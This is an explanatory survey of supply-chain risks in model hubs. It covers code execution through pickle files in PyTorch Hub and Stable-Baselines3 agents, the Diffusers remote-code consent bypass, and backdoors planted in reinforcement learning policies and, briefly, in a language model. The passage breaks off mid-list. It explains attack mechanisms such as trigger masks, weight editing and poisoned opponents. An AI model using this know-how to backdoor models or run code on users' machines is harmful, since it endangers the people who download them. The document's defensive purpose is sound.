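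Models with the same name can also differ from hub to hub. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues, 2022) compared 36 image classifier designs across four collections. For 12 of the 35 designs with published accuracy figures, the best and worst versions differed by more than 0.96 percentage points. ResNet V1 152 scored 76.6% in one collection and 78.31% in another. The second collection's smaller ResNet V1 101 scored 77.37%, so a user could get higher accuracy from a smaller model by choosing a different collection.

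These differences are in the accuracy each collection reports, which Montes and colleagues did not retest. They did measure how much computation each network needed, and found that one version of SqueezeNet 1.0 needed 2.31 times as much as another, apparently because one collection was offering the newer, more efficient SqueezeNet 1.1 under the old name.

Neither audit covered reinforcement learning, but the Breakout pages give some reason for caution. Three PPO agents for the same version of the game, made with Stable-Baselines3, are listed with average scores of 443.30, 385.80 and 339. The differences could come from settings, luck or how each uploader ran the test. Hugging Face gives the middle score as 385.80 ± 35.80 and marks it unverified.

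Checking such a score takes many games. If 35.80 is the standard deviation from game to game, the average of 10 games has a standard error of 35.80 ÷ √10 ≈ 11 points. A result 5% below the advertised score would be about 19 points short, which could easily be due to chance. Over 100 games, the standard error falls to about 3.6 points, and the same shortfall would be hard to attribute to chance, provided the uploader's average came from enough games.

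## How loading a downloaded model can run someone else's code

Testing a downloaded Breakout agent over 100 games gives a fair idea of how well it plays, but the user has to load the agent's file before the first game. If the file contains harmful code, that code will usually have run by then.

### Why reading a pickle file can run code

In a running program, a trained agent is a set of Python objects, such as arrays of weights, a table of settings and perhaps a function that lowers the learning rate over time. To save these objects, the program serialises them, writing them as bytes from which another program can rebuild them. Python's built-in format for this is pickle. PyTorch, the neural network library underneath Stable-Baselines3, also uses pickle by default, according to its *Serialization semantics*.

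A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects. A file with a few of the Breakout agent's settings might contain these:

1. Find the function `OrderedDict` in Python's `collections` module.
2. Call it, which produces an empty table.
3. Add the entry "stacked frames: 4" to the table.
4. Stop and return the table.

According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, the file stores only the names of `OrderedDict` and its module, not the code itself. When Python reads the file, it looks up these names on the user's machine and imports the module if necessary.

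Whoever writes the file chooses the name in step 1. An ordinary Python installation has functions that delete files, open network connections and pass commands to the operating system, and a pickle file can name one and supply its arguments. Python calls the function while it is still rebuilding the objects, before the user can inspect them. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a working Breakout agent.

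Banning function calls would make the pickle format useless for most models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on opening pickle files more safely, explains that a Python class can specify which function should rebuild its objects. An array of weights may need such a function to load its numbers into memory. A harmful file uses the same kind of instruction to call a different function.

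Python's documentation warns readers to "only unpickle data you trust". Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, years before most of today's model hubs existed.

### Loading a model from PyTorch Hub

PyTorch Hub runs the publisher's code as a normal part of loading a model. PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), the official documentation, describes the process behind the command `torch.hub.load`:

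1. The user names a GitHub repository and a model, and can also specify a branch or tag. Otherwise PyTorch uses the repository's default branch.
2. PyTorch looks for the repository on the user's list of trusted repositories. If it isn't there, PyTorch asks the user whether to trust it.
3. PyTorch downloads the repository, unless the computer already has a copy.
4. PyTorch imports a file called `hubconf.py` from the repository, as if the user had installed the repository as a package. Importing a Python file runs the code in it.
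5. PyTorch calls the function in `hubconf.py` that has the model's name. This function builds the network, usually loads the weights, and returns the model.

PyTorch Hub's loading command accepts any GitHub repository with a `hubconf.py`, whether or not anyone has reviewed it, although Jiang and colleagues classed the hub as gated in 2022.

Loading the weights creates another risk, because they may be on a different server from the code. PyTorch has a helper function that downloads weights from a web address and loads them. By default, it neither restricts what the pickle file can call nor checks the file's hash. A user who trusts the repository's owner with good reason may therefore still run code from someone who has replaced the weights on the other server.

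PyTorch added the trust question later. The accompanying note, *torch.hub security improvement*, acknowledged that the command had assumed that users trusted the repository. At first PyTorch only displayed a warning. Now it asks by default, although the source code of version 2.1 included PyTorch's own list of four trusted account names, including `pytorch` and `facebookresearch`. The user's list consists of repositories, so approving one probably covers anything its owner adds later.

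### Opening a Stable-Baselines3 agent

A Stable-Baselines3 agent is a zip archive with no separate program file, so it looks less like software than a PyTorch Hub repository does. `load_from_hub` downloads the archive, and a command such as `PPO.load` opens it. The library then reads the settings, rebuilds any objects that were too complex to save as plain text, and loads the weights into the network.

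The danger comes from how the library handles complicated objects. Zhou traced this process in version 2.1.0 in *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2024. The archive has a settings file in JSON, a plain text format. Some of the text in that file is encoded pickle data, which the library decodes and passes to pickle.

Python's documentation recommends JSON as safer than pickle for untrusted data, because reading JSON does not in itself let the data run code. But the JSON settings file contains pickle data, which can run code when Stable-Baselines3 decodes it.

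To download an agent from Hugging Face, a user now has to set `TRUST_REMOTE_CODE` to `True`. Stable-Baselines3's *Integrations* page explains that this allows the use of pickle, and asks users to make sure they can trust the organisation that published the agent. Its example downloads an agent from `sb3`, the developers' own account.

Users learn from the option that opening an agent can run code, which many would not have guessed. But it doesn't show which functions a particular file will call, or whether somebody has taken over the publisher's account. Users have to set it for both the official Breakout agent and a malicious copy, and people who set it every time will probably stop thinking about it.

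Its name is also confusing, because "remote code" suggests a program that users could read before agreeing to run it, and epsil's Breakout repository has no such program. To find the function calls, a user would have to unpack the archive, decode the text and examine the pickle instructions with a special tool.

The trust setting also applies at download, although the pickle data is dangerous later, when the library opens the archive. In the instructions for the RL Baselines3 Zoo, the user sets `TRUST_REMOTE_CODE` for the command that downloads the agent, then plays the agent with a second command that opens the archive but doesn't include the setting. Judging by these instructions, someone who gets the same archive from a colleague or through a web browser would never be asked whether they trust it.

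### The 2024 audit of Hugging Face libraries

Zhou reviewed 33 libraries that work with Hugging Face and found 58 unsafe calls to pickle, where a library loaded pickle data that an outsider could supply. The talk's summary lists 15 libraries with such calls, but the detailed results show them in only 12. The other three used pickle in ways Zhou did not count as unsafe.

Six of the 58 calls, in four libraries, were exploitable by someone following official instructions. NVIDIA's NeMo library had 24 unsafe calls and none of the six, so the number of unsafe calls in a library says little about the risk to an ordinary user. Five of the libraries in the detailed results are for reinforcement learning:

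| Library | Calls to pickle | Unsafe | Exploitable through official usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 2.1.0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| RL Baselines3 Zoo 2.1.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| mbrl-lib 0.2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ML-Agents | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample Factory 2.1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for RL Baselines3 Zoo is a little misleading, because Zhou's demonstration used the zoo's commands to reach the exploitable call in Stable-Baselines3. Zhou uploaded an agent for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with extra instructions in the encoded pickle data. A user who followed Hugging Face's guide to the zoo would download the agent, start it and run those instructions. They only created an empty file named HACKED. Hugging Face's scanner raised no alert because the archive appeared to contain ordinary JSON.

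Zhou also showed that such an agent could spread. The code that ran on the victim's computer could upload a copy of the infected repository to the victim's Hugging Face account, where other people might download it.

The audit describes particular past versions of the software. Stable-Baselines3's current instructions include a `TRUST_REMOTE_CODE` step, which seems to have been added since. The step makes it harder to run a stranger's code without realising it, but once a user agrees, pickle can still run any code in the file. PyTorch has made a more substantial change by restricting what its own loading command will do.

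### TensorFlow and Keras models

Other formats besides pickle have this problem. A model saved with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can include the weights and a graph, a list of the operations that turn an input into an output. Most of these operations do arithmetic, but TensorFlow also has operations that read and write files. An unsafe operation may therefore run when the model makes a prediction, after the file has loaded without incident.

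Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a layer called Lambda that can hold any Python function the model's author wrote. Older Keras files could store the function's compiled code along with the weights. Kellas and colleagues list H5, the format of many such files, among the formats that can run code during loading.

They also report that TensorFlow's SavedModel format permits operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, but that nobody had observed a real attack using it. Almost all the malicious models that researchers had found on Hugging Face used pickle. Attackers may have used pickle only because it is easier to exploit and more popular, so the lack of observed SavedModel attacks is weak evidence that a TensorFlow agent from a stranger is safe.

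### Loading only the weights

PyTorch addresses the pickle problem with a restricted loader. When a user sets `weights_only=True`, PyTorch refuses any function or class that is not on a short list. The original change, described in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, permits numbers, text, lists, tables and PyTorch's own arrays. The option was off by default at first. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that it would be on by default from version 2.6, and cited as one reason an attack in which an intern at ByteDance had put harmful code into model checkpoints.

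To measure how often the restricted loader blocks models, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models and were able to examine 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model called something the loader does not allow. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

A user whose model won't load can add the missing functions to the permitted list, but has to judge whether each one is safe. Turning the restriction off is easier. Flair, a library for analysing text, turned it off inside its own loading command, so its users lost the protection without choosing to.

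The restricted loader has also had flaws. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes one that let a specially made checkpoint corrupt the computer's memory, and possibly run code, even with the restriction on. Such an attack is much harder to write than a pickle file that names a function, but it's still a reason to keep PyTorch up to date.

The change leaves a bigger gap for Stable-Baselines3 users because it applies to PyTorch's loading command, while the call that Zhou exploited went directly to pickle. Even if an agent's weights passed through the restricted loader, loading its settings could still run code.

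### Replacing pickle with safetensors

A more thorough solution is to save the weights in a format that can't call functions. Hugging Face released one, safetensors, in September 2022. It stores only the values of the weights, and independent auditors have reviewed its security. A safetensors file contains none of the instructions that make pickle dangerous, but the policy still may not be trustworthy, because the weights themselves can contain a backdoor.

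Safetensors can't store arbitrary Python objects. A Breakout agent needs its settings as well as its weights, and Stable-Baselines3 saves some of those settings as pickle data. Most of them are simple enough that the developers could probably save them as text and rebuild the objects from the library's own code. They would have to change the archive format, and someone would have to convert the existing agents.

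The move away from pickle has been slow even for popular models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% of them still contained a pickle model, and 21% had models only in that format. Pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month.

Many repositories offer the same model in both formats, usually because the publisher converted it to safetensors and kept the pickle file for people with older software. The safetensors file helps only if the user's software loads it. These repositories had 1.7 billion downloads a month, but that figure doesn't show how many people loaded the pickle file.

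### A separate list for each library

PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library, whereas the restricted loader uses one list for all of them. It reads the library's source code, works out which objects a normal model contains, and permits only the functions needed to rebuild them. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore still load when the forbidden item is, for example, an unused record of its training.

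Kellas and colleagues tested both approaches on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries:

| Library | Models | Loaded with weights only | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

Both blocked all 84 malicious models in the test. The 62.3% is much lower than the survey of popular repositories would suggest, largely because 95 of the test models came from four libraries that the restricted loader couldn't handle. Whether the loader works for a user therefore depends mostly on which library made the model.

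PickleBall's failures had mundane causes. Some YOLO models referred to the same part of the library by two different names, and PickleBall recognised only one. The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but then opened another pickle file, which called a forbidden function. Speed isn't an obstacle, because making the list for a library is a one-time step that takes a median of 14 seconds, and PickleBall adds only about 2.6% to the average loading time.

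PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models deserves more caution, because none of the 84 models was designed to defeat it. Researchers had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall's lists still allow about 60 functions, and an attacker might find a harmful way to combine them. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out.

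None of the 16 libraries was for reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show how many Stable-Baselines3 agents PickleBall would load. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it. Someone would need to do similar work for Stable-Baselines3 and check that the list covered the objects in its older agents.

### Models that need their own code

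Even a safe weights file may not be enough to run a model. The weights are numbers, and the user also needs code that combines them. For a common design, the user's library already includes that code. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to publish code for it, or everyone else will have to write their own.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted how many repositories on five hubs included such code:

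| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

Few models on Hugging Face need custom code, but every model on PyTorch Hub does. The Hugging Face figure of 1.74% may be somewhat high, because it includes any repository with certain filenames, such as `tokenizer.py`, whether or not the model depends on those files. On the other hand, new model designs often come with custom code before standard libraries support them, so people who want the latest models need custom code more often than that figure suggests. Nearly two-thirds of the custom models on Hugging Face generate text.

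The Breakout agent would be easy to share without code. Stable-Baselines3 can build its standard network, so weights and plain text settings would be enough. A research agent with an unusual network would be harder to share this way.

Siddiq and colleagues also ran several programs that look for risky patterns in code. One of them, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code and 12 of the 26 on PyTorch Hub. Most of the Hugging Face warnings concerned a common and usually harmless way of checking for errors, so these figures should not be read as a rate of attacks. Other findings were more serious, including code that opened untrusted pickle files. A custom model can therefore expose users to the risks of pickle even when its own weights are in safetensors.

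Hugging Face's libraries ask users to set `trust_remote_code=True` before running a publisher's code. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 online discussions about this option and its equivalent on PyTorch Hub. Many users thought it only let the library read descriptive information about the model, and others confused it with choosing a particular version. Because these users misunderstood the option, setting it doesn't show that they knowingly agreed to run the publisher's code.

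### When the check and the loading happen at different times

In 2026, researchers found that Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, could run remote code even when the user had refused it. Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* that the library loaded a model in two stages. The first stage downloaded the model and checked whether it needed custom code. If it did and the user had not agreed, loading stopped. The second stage read the downloaded files again and ran any custom code it found, relying on the first stage's consent check.

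An attacker therefore had to make the second stage find code that the first had missed. There were several ways to do this:

- The two stages looked for custom code under different filenames. When the user hadn't asked for any, a mistake in the second stage made it look for a file with a particular odd name. If the repository had one, the library ran it.
- The repository could change between the stages. The library first requested the settings file, checked it, and then made a separate request for everything else. An attacker who altered the repository between the two requests could add code after the check.
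- The code could come from somewhere else. If the user took a model from one repository and custom code from another, the library checked only the first repository. If the model was already on the user's computer, the library skipped the download stage and the check with it.

Changing the repository at the right moment was difficult because the gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds, as measured by Zaban and Shani. But an attacker could keep trying. If 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, an average of 10,000 ÷ 86,400 × 0.3 ≈ 0.035 of them would be in the gap at each attempt, so the attacker would catch about one person every 29 attempts. The attack didn't work on people who already had all the files.

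Zaban and Shani work for Zafran, which sells security products and has an interest in dramatic findings, but their account has good independent support. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* describes the same misplaced check, and Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 1 May.

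According to The Hacker News, the maintainers suggested that people who couldn't update immediately use only trusted and audited repositories, and check local copies for unexpected Python files before loading them. Zaban and Shani also recommend pinning, or requesting a specific version of a model by its identifier. Pinning prevents a switch between the two requests because both get the same version. It would not have helped with the odd filename, because the pinned version could already have contained the harmful file.

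Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's much more widely used library for text models. It affects people who have already agreed to run a publisher's code. In some cases the library checks one version of the repository and then fetches the code from a newer one. It warns that the code has changed, but by default it runs the new code without waiting for the user to respond.

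## Hidden behaviour in a trained policy's weights

Loading a Breakout agent from a safetensors file can't run code, but the agent's weights may still contain a backdoor, and the user is very unlikely to find the trigger by chance.

The four frames that a typical Breakout network takes as input contain 28,224 pixels. If each pixel can have 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. The weights determine the agent's response to each input, and a user who watches even a thousand games sees only a tiny fraction of these responses. A scanner that searches for suspicious function calls doesn't help either, because the file contains none.

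### Defining the trigger

For an agent that plays from images, the trigger is often a small patch on the screen. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) is one of the earliest papers on backdoors in reinforcement learning. Its trigger was a 3-by-3 pixel square in the top left corner of Atari games, where it wouldn't interfere with play. A square that size covers 9 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 frame.

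In a later version of the paper, Kiourti and colleagues write the altered observation as

s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

Here s is the ordinary observation, and Δ holds the pixel values the attacker wants to insert. The mask m is 1 where the attacker replaces a pixel and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ∘ means multiplying numbers in matching positions.

Take a toy Breakout screen of 3 by 3 pixels, on which 0 is black and 1 is white. The wall fills the top row, the ball is in the middle and the paddle is below it. The attacker turns the top left pixel white:

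| Row | Observation s | Mask m | Inserted values Δ | Result s̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Middle | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0 |

The top left pixel changes from 0.4 to (1 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the ball stays at (1 − 0) × 0.9 + 0 × 0 = 0.9. A person would still see the same game with one odd pixel.

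### Measuring a backdoor

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, use three measures of a backdoor:

- Clean performance is the backdoored agent's average return without the trigger, as a share of a normal agent's.
- Loss of return under the trigger is the average drop in the agent's return when the trigger appears, compared with ordinary play.
- Attack success rate is the share of actions in triggered episodes that match the attacker's chosen action.

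Suppose a normal Breakout agent averages 400 points, while a backdoored one averages 392 without the trigger and 20 with it. The attacker wants the backdoored agent to do nothing when the trigger is present, and it does nothing in 900 of 1,000 triggered steps. Its clean performance is 392 ÷ 400 = 98%, its loss of return is (392 − 20) ÷ 392 ≈ 95%, and the attack success rate is 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%.

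The attack success rate should be compared with a baseline of 25%, because Breakout has four actions and an agent choosing among them at random would match the attacker's choice that often.

A large loss of return can also mislead, because a patch that covered the ball would ruin any agent's game. Kiourti and colleagues therefore require a normal policy π to earn about the same with and without the trigger:

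|J(π, E) − J(π, Ẽ)| < ε

J is the expected return, E is the ordinary game, Ẽ is the game with the trigger on screen, and ε is a small tolerance. If this condition holds and the suspect agent's return still collapses, the trigger has activated hidden behaviour in that agent's weights.

### BadNets and the Swedish road signs

The idea came from image classifiers. In their 2017 paper *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits. To the training set they added copies of some images with a bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. In one version, the false label was always the next digit up. The network gave more than 99% of marked images the intended wrong label. Its average error on unmarked images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the marked copies, so a test on ordinary digits would not have revealed the hidden behaviour.

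Gu and colleagues then trained a backdoored detector for American road signs, with stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. It classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on signs without stickers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on which sticker was the trigger, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

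The experiment that matters most for hubs involved a user who downloads the American detector and adapts it to Swedish signs. This user keeps the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and retrains the three layers after them from scratch on clean Swedish images. The backdoor survived in a weaker form:

| Swedish detector built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy with the sticker |
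|---|---|---|
| Honest American detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The backdoored version was more accurate on clean signs than the version without a backdoor, so a user comparing the two would have picked it. The sticker lowered the backdoored version's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. It lowered the other version's accuracy by 2.5 points, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11. The 25% drop in the paper's summary fits a different version, in which Gu and colleagues amplified the units that responded to the sticker. With 20-fold amplification, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with a sticker and to 68.3% on clean signs.

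The backdoor lasted because the user had kept the layers containing the units that responded to the sticker. A backdoor is less protected when the user retrains the whole network. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, point out that people who fine-tune language models usually adjust all the weights. They built a language-model backdoor that survived this kind of fine-tuning, published it on Hugging Face and reported it to the company, which confirmed the threat.

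### Bringing backdoors to reinforcement learning

Gu and colleagues could attach a false label to a marked image. A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards instead of labels, so Kiourti and colleagues tampered with the rewards. During training they occasionally put the grey square on the screen, then rewarded the agent for taking the action they wanted and penalised it for taking any other.

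The penalty turned out to be essential, and an attempt on Breakout without it failed. The training method makes an action more likely if it earns more than the agent expects from that screen. If the square only ever brings rewards, the agent learns to expect them whenever the square appears, so the chosen action has no special advantage.

Kiourti and colleagues tampered with only 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%. When they altered 1 million instead, the agent never learned to play Breakout properly. Concentrating the 20,000 in one part of the training also failed.

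To measure the damage, they kept the square on screen from a random moment until the agent lost a life. In Breakout, a normal agent lasted 822 frames on average and scored 250 points, while the backdoored agent lasted 24 frames and scored 1 point. The ball takes about 20 frames to come back to the paddle, so the backdoored agent typically missed it on its next return. The effect on survival time was less clear in Crazy Climber, a game about scaling a building. The backdoored agent lasted 423 frames on average and the normal agent 664, with standard deviations of about 480 for both, although the backdoored agent scored nothing while the normal agent scored 13,870.

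Kiourti and colleagues report that their agents took the attacker's chosen action 99% to 100% of the time in all five games. Vyas and colleagues later measured an attack success rate of only 26.90% for TrojDRL on Breakout, barely above the 25% expected from random actions, though the agent still lost 53.13% of its return. One possible explanation is that they ran a variant of TrojDRL that teaches the agent to act almost at random when it sees the trigger. Another is that the method is fragile. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it on 38 combinations of task and backdoor and found that it worked inconsistently or failed outright when they changed the task or the size of the false reward.

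TrojDRL needs access to the training process. Someone who trains their own agent and uploads it to a hub already has that access, but an attacker would have to gain it to corrupt an agent that other people trained and trust, such as the official Breakout agent from the Stable-Baselines3 developers.

### Altering an agent after training

In InfrectroRL, the main attack in Vyas and colleagues' paper, the attacker directly changes some of a finished agent's weights, without its training data or any further training. This takes minutes on a graphics processor. The attacker could then upload the altered copy under a name close to the original's. The download commands for official and unofficial agents are so alike that some users would probably get the wrong one.

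A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and in many networks it outputs zero unless the total is high enough. InfrectroRL takes over a chain of these units, one in each layer. The first unit now responds only when the few pixels where the trigger will appear closely match the attacker's pattern, and no longer responds to the ball, the paddle or the wall.

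On an ordinary screen, that unit and the rest of the chain output zero, so the remaining units choose the action much as they did before. When the trigger appears, the chain's signal grows from layer to layer until it outweighs everything else in the network, and the agent takes the attacker's action whatever the ball is doing.

The attack hardly changes ordinary test scores, for two reasons. The user's test games don't contain the trigger, so the chain contributes nothing to them. The attack also uses only a few units, and a network with many units can usually perform well without them. Playing more games gives a more precise estimate of clean performance but no information about the trigger.

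Vyas and colleagues tested InfrectroRL on six Atari games, using 150 evaluation episodes. The agents had trained with the PPO algorithm for 10 million steps.

| Game | Clean performance | Loss of return under the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.25% |
| Breakout | 100.00% | 98.67% | 99.86% |
| Qbert | 85.21% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Space Invaders | 100.00% | 73.41% | 100.00% |
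| Seaquest | 87.25% | 97.64% | 100.00% |
| Beam Rider | 94.36% | 75.63% | 100.00% |

The attack works almost perfectly on Breakout. An agent that scored 400 before the attack would still score 400 in testing, but about 5 with the trigger on screen.

The attack worked less well on Qbert and Seaquest, where the altered agents lost about 15% and 13% of their ordinary return. A user could detect this loss by comparing the altered agent with the original over 100 games or so. But a user who has only the altered copy can't make that comparison, and the attacker can advertise the lower score. Agents trained with different random seeds vary a good deal, so a score 15% below somebody else's wouldn't look suspicious.

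In Space Invaders and Beam Rider, the agent took the attacker's action every time but still kept about a quarter of its return. Controlling an agent's actions therefore doesn't always make it fail, because an agent that repeats one action can still score in some games. On Beam Rider, InfrectroRL did less damage than the three other attacks in the comparison, including TrojDRL, which reduced the agent's return by 93.45%.

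In follow-up tests on four games, changing the trigger's size or the target action made little difference. Vyas and colleagues suspect that almost any repeated action eventually leaves an agent stuck in a corner or unable to move. They also report that InfrectroRL got past two published defences. They describe a second attack, TrojanentRL, which is hidden in a training library instead of the finished weights.

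### What the mathematical bound covers

Vyas and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such an attack can reduce an agent's performance when the trigger is absent. The altered agent then earns the same expected return as the original would with the sacrificed units removed. The difference in expected return between the original and this pruned version is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on how differently the game unfolds under the two versions, and the other on how strongly the disconnected part of the input influenced the original agent's output, relative to the randomness in its actions. If that part had little influence, removing it lowers the return only slightly, and the change is hard to detect from scores.

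The proof assumes a much simpler agent than the usual Atari player. Its network has one fully connected hidden layer, and it draws its actions from a normal distribution, which suits continuous actions such as setting the force of a motor. An Atari agent chooses from a list of buttons and normally uses convolutional layers. The proof also assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that rewards are bounded. Vyas and colleagues say the proof extends easily to more fully connected layers, but leave convolutional networks to future research.

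The limit is also loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, so any two policies differ by at most 100. Let δ be the largest average gap between the two versions' probabilities for what happens next. The part of the limit that depends on δ is

2 × 0.99 × δ ÷ (1 − 0.99)² = 19,800 × δ

Once δ passes about 0.5%, this is more than 100, so the limit rules nothing out. The evidence that a backdoor can leave an Atari agent's score intact comes from six games that Vyas and colleagues ran, but the score fell noticeably in two of them.

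### Policies that learn from recorded trajectories

Some newer policies, of which the Decision Transformer is the best known, learn from recordings of earlier play instead of by trial and error. Each recording, called a trajectory, is a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. The policy takes the latest part of a trajectory and the total reward it should aim for, and predicts the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word.

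Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *TrojanTO* that false rewards had almost no effect on these policies. The policies are trained to reproduce recorded actions, so an attacker has to change the link between observations and actions. TrojanTO does this after the original training by alternately adjusting the policy and the trigger. It needs about 0.3% of the trajectories, whereas an earlier attack that poisoned the training data used 10%.

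Dai and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks, including walking robots, a maze and a kitchen, with three policy designs. The trigger changed three of the numbers the policy receives at each step (3 of 11 for the one-legged Hopper robot).

On average, the attack succeeded 71.9% of the time, and the policies kept 91.4% of their clean performance. The success rate isn't comparable with InfrectroRL's because Dai and colleagues triggered the backdoor at a single step in each episode and counted a success only if every motor command came close to its target value. That is harder than making an agent press one of a few buttons.

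Results also varied widely around the averages. With the Decision Transformer, the attack worked every time on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, but only 36.2% of the time on Hopper and 29.6% in the maze. In the kitchen it nearly always worked but left the policy with only 45.5% of its clean performance, which most users would notice. The choice of target also mattered. In a preliminary test on the simulated walker, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time when the target commands were at the extreme end of their range, but only 11% of the time when they were zero.

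In a variant of the attack, one brief trigger made the policy repeat the attacker's action for up to 15 steps after the trigger had gone, because the triggered observation was still in the recent history the policy used for each prediction. Normal behaviour returned once that observation dropped out of the history. Fine-tuning was the most effective of the defences that Dai and colleagues tried.

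### Whether an attacker can show the agent a trigger

All of these attacks require someone to show the agent the trigger. Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the policy's observations while it runs, and Ma and colleagues make a similar assumption. This is a strong assumption for Breakout on a home computer, because someone who can change pixels inside the game has already broken into the machine and could control the game directly. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) argue in *BACKDOORL* that this requirement limits the earlier attacks to simple systems such as Atari games.

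The objection is much weaker for a robot or a car, because other people can change its surroundings. Gu and colleagues set off their road-sign backdoor with a Post-it note, without touching the detector's software. An attacker may also need only a moment, as in Ma and colleagues' example of a trigger that forces a self-driving car into a sharp turn.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an attacker in the real world can usually change only some of a robot's inputs. Its proposed attack uses printable triggers and outperformed earlier backdoor attacks on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) also reports backdoors that carried over from a simulator to real robots.

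In a game between several agents, an attacker may not need to tamper with the agent's observations to trigger the hidden behaviour. The agent already observes its opponent's moves, and Wang and colleagues use those moves as the trigger.

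## Backdoors that enter through opponents, simulators and library code

Wang and colleagues used an opponent's moves as a trigger, but their attacker also built the victim's policy. People who train their own agents avoid that danger, but they still rely on other people's software. To train an agent for Pong, Atari's two-player tennis game, a user might download the game, a learning library and an opponent for the agent to practise against. The maker of any of these can influence what the agent learns.

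### Where an attacker can get in

Vyas and colleagues divide the making of an agent into five stages:

1. Source: the user gets training code or a pretrained checkpoint from a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face.
2. Components: the user adds libraries, configuration files and wrappers, such as the code that presses fire in Breakout.
3. Build: the computer trains or fine-tunes the network.
4. Packaging: someone compresses the weights and settings into a file, such as a zip archive.
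5. Deployment: the agent runs in a simulator or in the real world.

Vyas and colleagues also treat the person or company that assembles all this as part of the chain. That may be a contributor who uses a pseudonym.

The earliest compromised stage is called the point of infection. If a user installs a tampered library on Monday and uses it to train an agent on Tuesday, the point of infection is Monday's installation, even though the backdoor enters the agent's weights during training.

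TrojDRL and most other early attacks interfere with the build stage. InfrectroRL, which edits a finished agent's weights, works at the source or packaging stage. Opponents, simulators and libraries are components that an attacker can tamper with before the user writes any code.

### An opponent that loses on purpose

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, built a practice opponent that plants a backdoor in whichever agent trains against it. They call this attack the Supply-Chain Backdoor. The opponent makes only legal moves and never tampers with the learner's weights, observations or recorded rewards.

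It switches between four kinds of behaviour:

1. Most of the time, it plays to win.
2. At random moments it gives the trigger, which is to do nothing for four steps in a row.
3. It then watches the learner's response. A small network works out the learner's moves from changes on the screen, with more than 99.5% accuracy.
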